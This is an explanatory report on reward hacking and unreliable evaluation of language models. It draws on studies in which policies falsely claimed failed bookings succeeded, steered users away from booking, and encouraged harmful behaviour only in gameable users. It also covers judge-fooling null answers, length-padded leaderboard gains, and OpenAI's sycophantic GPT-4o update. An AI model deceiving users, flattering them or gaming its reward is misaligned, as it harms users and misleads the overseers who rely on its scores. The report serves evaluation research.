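Adding another check to the reward does not always reduce hacking. The researchers added points for mentioning objects in the image, and a program checked for these mentions by matching keywords. The hacking rate rose at all four model sizes, from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest, perhaps because a model can name objects without using them in its answer. On questions about charts, a language model that could see the image did the checking instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers credit the more reliable check, although the two tests also used different tasks.

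People giving feedback can miss exploits in a similar way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users, which were also language models. In one task, the policy had to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that always returned an error. The users could not see the error and tended to rate the policy poorly when it mentioned one. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, so its average rating rose as it became less honest.

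The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The policy stopped claiming false bookings, but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag this behavior, although the researchers had shown it the tool's errors and told it that hiding them was deceptive. Someone who only counted false bookings would have concluded that the filter had worked.

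### Harm confined to a few users

In another of these experiments, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. Most rated sound advice higher. The researchers made a minority "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behavior. The gameable users' background notes suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

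Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and advise the others appropriately. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no differently from the starting model. Those tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that developers inspect flagged outputs from the training prompts themselves.

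The training method helps explain how such a small group could have that effect. In each round, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones. If every harmful conversation with the 2% ranked in the top sixteenth, those conversations would make up 32% of the positive examples. A reader would then need only eight random conversations from the top sixteenth to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, compared with 149 from the full set.

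Averages for separate groups of users could also reveal the harm, but only if the developer knew which groups to compare. In a follow-up, gameable users differed from the others only in that their favorite color was red instead of blue. The policy learned to target the users who liked red, faster than when the notes described them as gullible. Few developers would think to compare ratings by favorite color. Some divisions are more obvious, such as ChatGPT's personality settings. The goblin mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality.

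Such an exploit is easier to detect when the policy targets users poorly. When the researchers gave both groups identical opening messages, the policy could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable, so almost any small random sample of conversations would include a harmful reply.

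These experiments used no real people, and some of the setups were deliberately artificial. They show that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it does so in deployed products. Harmful behavior also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters when all users gave gameable feedback, so the problem was not limited to one model.

### One bad run out of five

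Averages over training runs can also hide failures. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a small reward model, with five random seeds per setup. They compared the usual KL penalty with a chi-squared divergence penalty, which penalizes answers much more heavily if they were very unlikely under the starting model. GPT-4o-mini then judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's.

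With the best KL setting, the median win rate across five runs was 51.5%, which suggests a slight improvement. But the runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, because one had learned to exploit the reward. The median doesn't reflect this because it ignores how far the lowest value falls. The mean can't have been higher than 44.5%, which would have signaled a problem but described none of the runs well. With the chi-squared penalty, the median was 52.8% and the runs ranged only from 52.0% to 54.0%.

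The gold reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues measured with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, did not reveal the bad run either. The five KL runs had a median gold reward of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 for models trained without any penalty. With only five values, a standard deviation that small means no run can have scored below about 16. The win rates appear to come from the same five models. If so, the gold reward model scored the bad run nearly as high as the starting model, while GPT-4o-mini picked the starting model's answer about 88% of the time. Reading a few pairs of answers would help determine which evaluation was right.

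*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs. If one run in five goes wrong, a developer who trains once has an 80% chance of missing the failure, and one who trains three times still has a 51% chance. Five runs are too few to establish the rate, because one failure in five is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

### A claim that fits chance

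In 3 of 12 training settings, *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) found reward hacking on some individual prompts but not in the averages over all prompts. The study used models about the size of GPT-2 and compared their answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. A change counted as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose from one checkpoint to the next while a Claude judge's score fell. Abahana applied this rule to each prompt and to the averages.

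The highest rate of such changes was in an aggressive run with no KL penalty, where 37 of 256 met the definition. In 136 others, at least one of the two scores stayed the same. The remaining changes fall into four groups:

| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Proxy reward fell | 30 | 27 |

If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, each group would contain about 30 changes. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the counts are well within what chance would produce. The proxy reward rose in only 63 of these 120 changes, which gives little reason to think the policy was exploiting the reward model.

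The pooled results from all settings are less clearly random. The two scores moved in opposite directions 249 times and in the same direction 199 times. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, but the same prompts recur across cases. Of the 249 cases, the proxy reward rose and the judge's score fell in 127, and the reverse happened in 122. This near-even split fits a reward model whose quality ratings often differ from the judge's. A policy that was learning to exploit those differences should have produced noticeably more cases where the proxy reward rose and the judge's score fell.

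Some of the changes probably come from the judge's inconsistency. In the reference settings, the two scores never changed together, but one of them changed in 94 of 512 cases. Most likely, the answers were identical and the judge scored them differently the second time. Each judge scored each answer only once, so this inconsistency directly affects the counts.

One of the three settings with hidden exploits depends on a single case out of 128. The other two have 12 and 19 cases, but we would expect some when scores fluctuate. If chance alone put about 30 of every 256 changes into the reward-hacking group, 64 prompts would almost always include at least one such change. Abahana's confidence interval for the share of settings with hidden exploits runs from 0% to 50%.

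Abahana also argues that the failures were concentrated in particular prompts, because 38 of the 64 met the definition more than once, but chance could account for that number. There were 127 such changes, about two per prompt, and scattering them at random, with each setting keeping its own rate, would give repeats on 38 or 39 prompts.

Some answers got worse. When asked about tax software, one model first named H&R Block and TurboTax, but at a later checkpoint it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The judges' scores dropped from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4, while the proxy reward rose by 0.18. A reader can see immediately that the second answer is bad, but one small rise in reward is too little evidence to conclude that training taught the model to write it.

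Abahana acknowledges that it lacks repeated judging and human checks. Scoring the same answers several times would show how many apparent cases the judge's inconsistency alone can produce. People could then read the answers whose scores changed by more than that inconsistency explains.

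## Win rates that rose without better answers

Scoring the same answers several times averages out a judge's random errors, but not a consistent bias toward long or flattering answers. The win rate counts answers preferred for those reasons as wins. High win rates also help companies promote new models, which gives developers a reason to train for whatever raises them.

### How comparisons become a score

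An automatic win rate needs a set of prompts, a baseline model's answers to them, and an LLM judge. In AlpacaEval, as described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the baseline answers to the 805 prompts and acted as the judge. For each prompt, it compared the two answers in random order and returned the probability that the new model's answer was better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If the judge gives the new model 90% on half the prompts and 30% on the rest, the win rate is 60%. Because the probabilities express the judge's confidence, a slightly neater answer can add more to the win rate than a much better one that the judge is unsure about.

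Arena-Hard makes the same kind of comparison on 500 prompts. In MT-Bench, an older test with 80 questions, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline.

The best-known human-voted leaderboard started at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena, and is now simply Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear after the vote, and later votes don't affect the ranking. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site turns votes into ratings. It gives each model a strength β and chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes under the formula

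P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Reward models use the same formula, with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each model. The site calculates the strengths from all the votes together, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly. It reports these strengths on the Elo scale. A model's rating therefore reflects its win rate against all the other models, and it rises with anything voters like.

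### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies. Training raised the reward on all three, and the answers grew longer.

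To separate the two effects, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained policies with a reward that ignored content:

1 − |length/L − 1|

This reward reaches its maximum of 1 when an answer is exactly L tokens long. Finally, they took eight answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the longest. The win rates in the table are measured against the starting model's ordinary answers.

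| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after ordinary training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a shaky estimate because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

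The reward model, trained on thousands of preferences, produced no more wins than the length-only reward, which just counts tokens. Twelve simulated annotators, all using OpenAI models, judged responses to 500 prompts per dataset, so differences of one or two points between the two rewards are well within sampling error.

Length alone does not explain why the judge preferred the length-only policy's answers. On WebGPT, that policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it barely changed on Stack.

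Another of their experiments shows that a higher reward can make little difference to which answers a judge prefers. On WebGPT, rescaling the reward during training shortened answers from 230 tokens to 128 and lowered the average reward from 0.25 to −0.05, yet the judge chose the shorter answers 49% of the time in a direct comparison. The same change hurt on the other two datasets, where the rescaled policies won 46% and 41% of the time.

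These are small models from 2023, but the rubric-trained medical model also padded its answers in 2026.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because people in their data showed a similar bias toward longer answers. Once the test became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably would not have worked on people. Dubois and colleagues showed this by asking models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Each cell below gives the raw win rate, then the length-corrected one, in percent.

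| Model | Concise answers | Standard answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It models the judge's preference on each prompt as

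P(win) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ]

The first term is the difference in general quality between the model m and the baseline b. In the second, Δ is how much longer the model's answer is, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so extra length counts for less once an answer is much longer. The third term allows for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

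The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a regression to all the models on the leaderboard to estimate each prompt's difficulty, γ.
2. Fit the other coefficients separately for each model. This way, adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores.
3. Set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the prompts.

Suppose an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 1, and the other terms cancel out. The formula then predicts a 68% chance of winning. With the length term removed, it predicts 50%.

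Correcting for length changed some rankings a great deal. An open model from Snorkel, tuned on preferences and sampled 16 times per prompt, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, more than twice the 15.8% of the June 2023 GPT-4. Its answers were also more than twice as long. After the correction, the two models were nearly level, at 30.0% for Snorkel's and 30.2% for GPT-4.

Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so this is only moderate evidence of an improvement. Chatbot Arena's voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so a score that agrees with them does not necessarily measure quality. If the rise is real, the judge was probably even more biased toward longer answers than the voters were.

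#### What the correction leaves in

The correction worked best for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the June 2023 GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful. The correction adjusts only for length, so it can't separate useful detail from padding.

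Developers can also exploit the correction. If someone cuts a model's weak answers down to a few characters, the regression attributes their losses to their length and predicts that longer versions would have won. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and the simplest version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. They then added a constraint that attributes poor results to the model first, which lowered the figure to 12.2%, more than three times the raw win rate.

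Other biases, such as a preference for lists, remain in the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could include them, but someone first has to identify each bias and find a way to measure it.

### One answer for every prompt

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text. The table compares it with the best verified models on each leaderboard before October 2024. GPT-4 Turbo judged all the tests.

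| Test | Null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction added almost ten points to the null model's win rate because the model's output was short. The score alone does not distinguish the null model from an excellent one. Anyone who glanced at a single output would see that it did not answer the question, and Zheng and colleagues expect that human judges would never choose it. A program that counted distinct answers would also show that the model gave the same answer to all 805 prompts.

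The researchers wrote the text to confuse the judge. Ordinary constant answers containing self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons. The experiment shows that a judge can fail completely, but not that preference training would lead a policy to the same text. A policy can still end up close to a constant answer, as the one that replied "Thought Process:" to nearly everything did.

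### Llama 4 on LMArena

Human voters can also favor a style, though they would have rejected the null model. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the mid-sized one, Maverick, quickly took second place on LMArena. Meta's announcement credited the rating of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version". That version, listed on the leaderboard as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the model that people could download.

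LMArena responded to questions by publishing more than 2,000 of its head-to-head comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. A journalist who read them for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters kept choosing answers that were often wrong and far too wordy. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter struggled to find a Maverick answer that did not open by praising the user's question. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the answers as full of emojis and says users noticed that the released model had a plainer style.

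These readers didn't follow a common procedure, and they already suspected that something was wrong. Surge AI, which sells data labeling and so has a commercial interest in criticizing volunteer votes, read 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if the votes had been coin tosses. This disagreement doesn't establish that the voters were wrong, but emojis and praise at the start of an answer are easy to recognize, and several readers reported them independently.

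LMArena then added the released model. It ranked 32nd by April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

Meta and LMArena gave different accounts. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had correctly labeled this one experimental. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as developers were expected to, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference".

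The rating of 1,417 did measure how often voters preferred the experimental model. But people mistook it for a rating of the released model, and perhaps also assumed that voters were rewarding accuracy, and more votes would not have corrected either mistake.

### Choosing the best of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the problem went beyond one model. It identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from chance, since the top variant was usually lucky as well as good. The paper also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. In its experiment, access to such data brought relative gains of up to 112% on Arena-Hard.

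Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, lists Cohere Labs, Princeton and Stanford among the authors' institutions. The authors from Cohere Labs have a stake in the leaderboard because their lab is part of a company that sells its own models.

LMArena, since renamed Arena, disputed several of the claims. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It estimated the benefit of selection at about 11 Elo points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge on a fixed set of prompts, so a 112% gain there is not direct evidence of how human voters would rate a model.

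A calculation supports the estimate of 11 points. With 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would look about 14 points (2.2 standard errors) better than it is. A 14-point advantage raises the win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%, so luck can't explain most of the difference between second place and 32nd.

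But new votes remove only the part of the advantage that comes from luck. If one of the 27 variants flatters users and voters like flattery, it will keep its lead no matter how many more votes are cast. LMArena's argument that any substantial increase in a rating has to come from substantial improvements to the model holds only if voters' preferences are a good measure of quality, and the Maverick answers had cast doubt on that.

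### Style controls in 2026

Arena still adjusts its ratings for style, using a method that Li and colleagues introduced in August 2024. They add the differences in style between the two answers to the rating formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four features are length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, z₁ is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, before a final rescaling. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The coefficients γ account for whatever part of the voting these features predict, and ranking the models by their strengths β then compares them as if their answers had the same style.

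Length had by far the largest effect. With the control applied, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Two weeks after the dispute over Maverick, Arena tried adding controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model sorted into five categories. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking with these controls. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, with 54% of the votes, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. Tone can be part of what the user requested, so controlling for it sometimes removes a good reason for the vote.

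Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several later adjustments. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard back to uncorrected ratings by default, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. It found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, so it added both effects to the formula.

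Other rules address the Maverick problem directly. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants an early public listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Companies may still test multiple private variants, but a score from anonymous testing remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release.

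#### Does the control work?

The evidence is limited because Li and colleagues' analysis is observational, and they warn that it can miss hidden causes. For example, if explaining its reasoning makes a model's answers both more accurate and longer, controlling for length wrongly attributes some of its wins to length. They planned randomized trials, but Arena's changelog lists none through October 2026. Such a trial could show voters plain and decorated versions of the same content and test whether their preferences match the estimated coefficients.

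Maverick offers a rough test of style control. Controlling for only length and formatting moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder, still far above the released version's 32nd. If the two versions differed only in style, they would have ranked about equally under a perfect control. The gap suggests that the control did not account for much of what voters liked, such as the opening praise. But Meta may have changed more than the style, and the two rankings come from different days and perhaps different settings.

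AlpacaEval's correction is better supported, because Dubois and colleagues had the same models write both short and long answers. The results still varied widely between models.

Arena has also begun to measure behavior instead of votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks with tools, using signals such as how often users download a file or ask for another attempt. In October it added an index of failures that includes unauthorized actions and false claims to have completed a task. These scores can also mislead. Until September 30, models earned credit for responding to correction only when they fixed a mistake. Arena explained when it changed the formula that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit.

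### What a win rate detects well

Win rates are good at detecting large differences in ability. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. All three produced the same ranking, even though two of the judges placed a rival above themselves. Asking Alpaca 7B, a weak early chatbot, for more detail raised its win rate only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

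Win rates also detect declines in quality that the judge can recognize. Human comparisons showed that over-trained summarizers had become worse while their reward was still rising. A win rate is most informative when the two models write in a similar style, as successive checkpoints from one run often do, because the judge then has less reason to choose based on style.

Developers can learn more from a win rate by comparing it with the win rate of a simple trick. The rule that copied a source's first three sentences provided that comparison for summaries, and picking the longest of eight answers can provide one for chat. On Stack, the model produced by ordinary training won 58% of comparisons with the starting model, and picking the starting model's longest answer won 57%.

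## Two failures in ChatGPT and the signals OpenAI had

Before releasing a new ChatGPT model, OpenAI runs an A/B test, its own version of a win rate. It gives the model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those to the current model. In April 2025, users in such a test liked a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI released it. Days later, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. A year after that, OpenAI explained why its models had been mentioning goblins more and more often, a less serious problem. In both cases, OpenAI's measurements had looked normal, and people who talked to the models noticed the problem first.

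### The flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI started the rollout, and completed it the next day.
- Saturday and Sunday, April 26 and 27: staff monitored early usage and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly.
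- Monday, April 28: OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI writes that, besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

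Those employees said OpenAI chose the update by building many versions, keeping the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and testing these on users. The version that staff came to call HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Choosing a version this way mildly optimizes for users' approval, much as keeping the best of several answers does.

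### How the reward changed

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

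Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but such changes can still do harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward takes 1 point from a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points for flattery. With any one change, a flattering answer still scores 0.6 points less than a plain one, so tests of the separate changes would find nothing wrong. With all three, it scores 0.2 points more, and training starts to produce flattery.

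The other changes included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It called the whole explanation an early assessment.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a model would learn from ratings of single answers rather than from choices between two, and Lambert thinks it was too easy to over-optimize. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer, as when someone asks ChatGPT about their own business plan and then rates the reply. OpenAI's two accounts contain no reward curves or weights, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

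### The release checks

OpenAI's review had several parts. Red teaming, in the fourth row, means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged its behavior | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
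| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, for the most advanced models or risky new products | No result reported |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

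None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test could not make up for this, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. If users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on their ratings makes the model agree more, and the higher approval rate then counts as an improvement in the A/B test. A gold reward model trained on the proxy's own preference data has the same weakness.

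A later experiment supports the assumption about users. The Tom's Guide article *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, that tested 11 models on personal dilemmas. The models sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

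The baseline for the A/B test may have been another weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March model OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. CEO Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". If HH was tested against that March model, the test could show only whether users liked the additional flattery, not what the March update had already added.

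### A problem without a name, or a warning overruled

OpenAI's explanation describes two separate failures. First, its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The second failure was the decision to launch. OpenAI considered whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

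The employees' account makes the first failure less plausible. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this as a problem of sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test finding. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before launch and lacked only a measurement of it.

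OpenAI could have measured sycophancy. Its guidelines already listed it as a behavior to avoid, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

Outside commentators focused on the decision. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. Lambert, who was more sympathetic, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, most of them good, and notes that many models seem slightly strange before release without anyone being able to say why. A company that held back every model that made a tester uneasy might release very few. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had raised similar concerns about versions that turned out fine, so we can't use their track record to judge how much weight their concerns deserved.

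However, OpenAI could have tested the complaint about HH before choosing between the testers and the A/B results. As the employees describe it, the complaint was specific enough for staff to count how often the behavior occurred. They could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred prompts, hidden which version wrote each answer, and marked every answer that praised the user or endorsed a bad idea. A large difference would have supported the testers' impression with a number to compare with the A/B results.

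### What OpenAI promised and what followed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat behavior problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give spot checks more weight in the final decision
- let volunteers try some models before release, in an "alpha" phase
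- test more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, the public document that describes how they should behave
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The card has no score for the withdrawn April version of GPT-4o, so readers can't tell whether the evaluation would have caught it.

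OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the improvement in the offline score is weaker evidence than it would be if the measure had been kept out of training. A model can learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive* similarly warns that training against noticeable flattery may teach a model to flatter without people realizing it, though it accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement in the short term. Two outside studies offer some reassurance. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

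Evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise to block launches is mixed. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* reports that this reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) included emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, in the standard review. Both new models did slightly worse on the offline evaluation than the models they replaced. The Instant model also seemed worse in A/B tests, though with low statistical confidence, and OpenAI released it anyway. It still did better than the version from August.

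OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time of that launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer model was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The message shows that usage still counted heavily six months after the rollback, though the timing doesn't prove that the goal influenced the release.

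OpenAI faced conflicting signals again with GPT-5.3 Instant. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports worse offline results on self-harm than for GPT-5.2 Instant, but no increase in undesirable responses in online tests. OpenAI launched the model and said it would investigate the difference. The online results are weak reassurance because these responses are so rare that small A/B tests measure them with wide error bars, as OpenAI had explained in the GPT-5.1 addendum. Neither launch clearly broke OpenAI's promise to weigh behavior problems seriously, since it had not promised to stop every release with a lower score.

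The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 cards give no separate sycophancy scores, which makes progress since GPT-5 hard to follow from outside. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gathered feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, which partly fulfills its promise of an alpha phase. On October 29, 2026, it changed the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, and the release notes listed less "excessively flattering language" as an aim, Tom's Guide reports in French. OpenAI announced the change, as promised, but evidently still thought its model flattered users too much.

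### The goblin investigation

After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% and "gremlin" 52%. No evaluation score had fallen and no training metric had spiked. The frequencies did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI describes no further work on them until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed many more uses of the words.

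The second analysis found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

The concentration alone did not show that the reward was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. A model might produce goblins by following those instructions. OpenAI's comparison of training outputs, made with the help of its coding agent, Codex, is better evidence. The Nerdy reward favored creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that fits this percentage is 21, with 16 favoring creature words. If each of 21 datasets were equally likely to lean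 either way, 16 or more would favor creature words only about 1% of the time.

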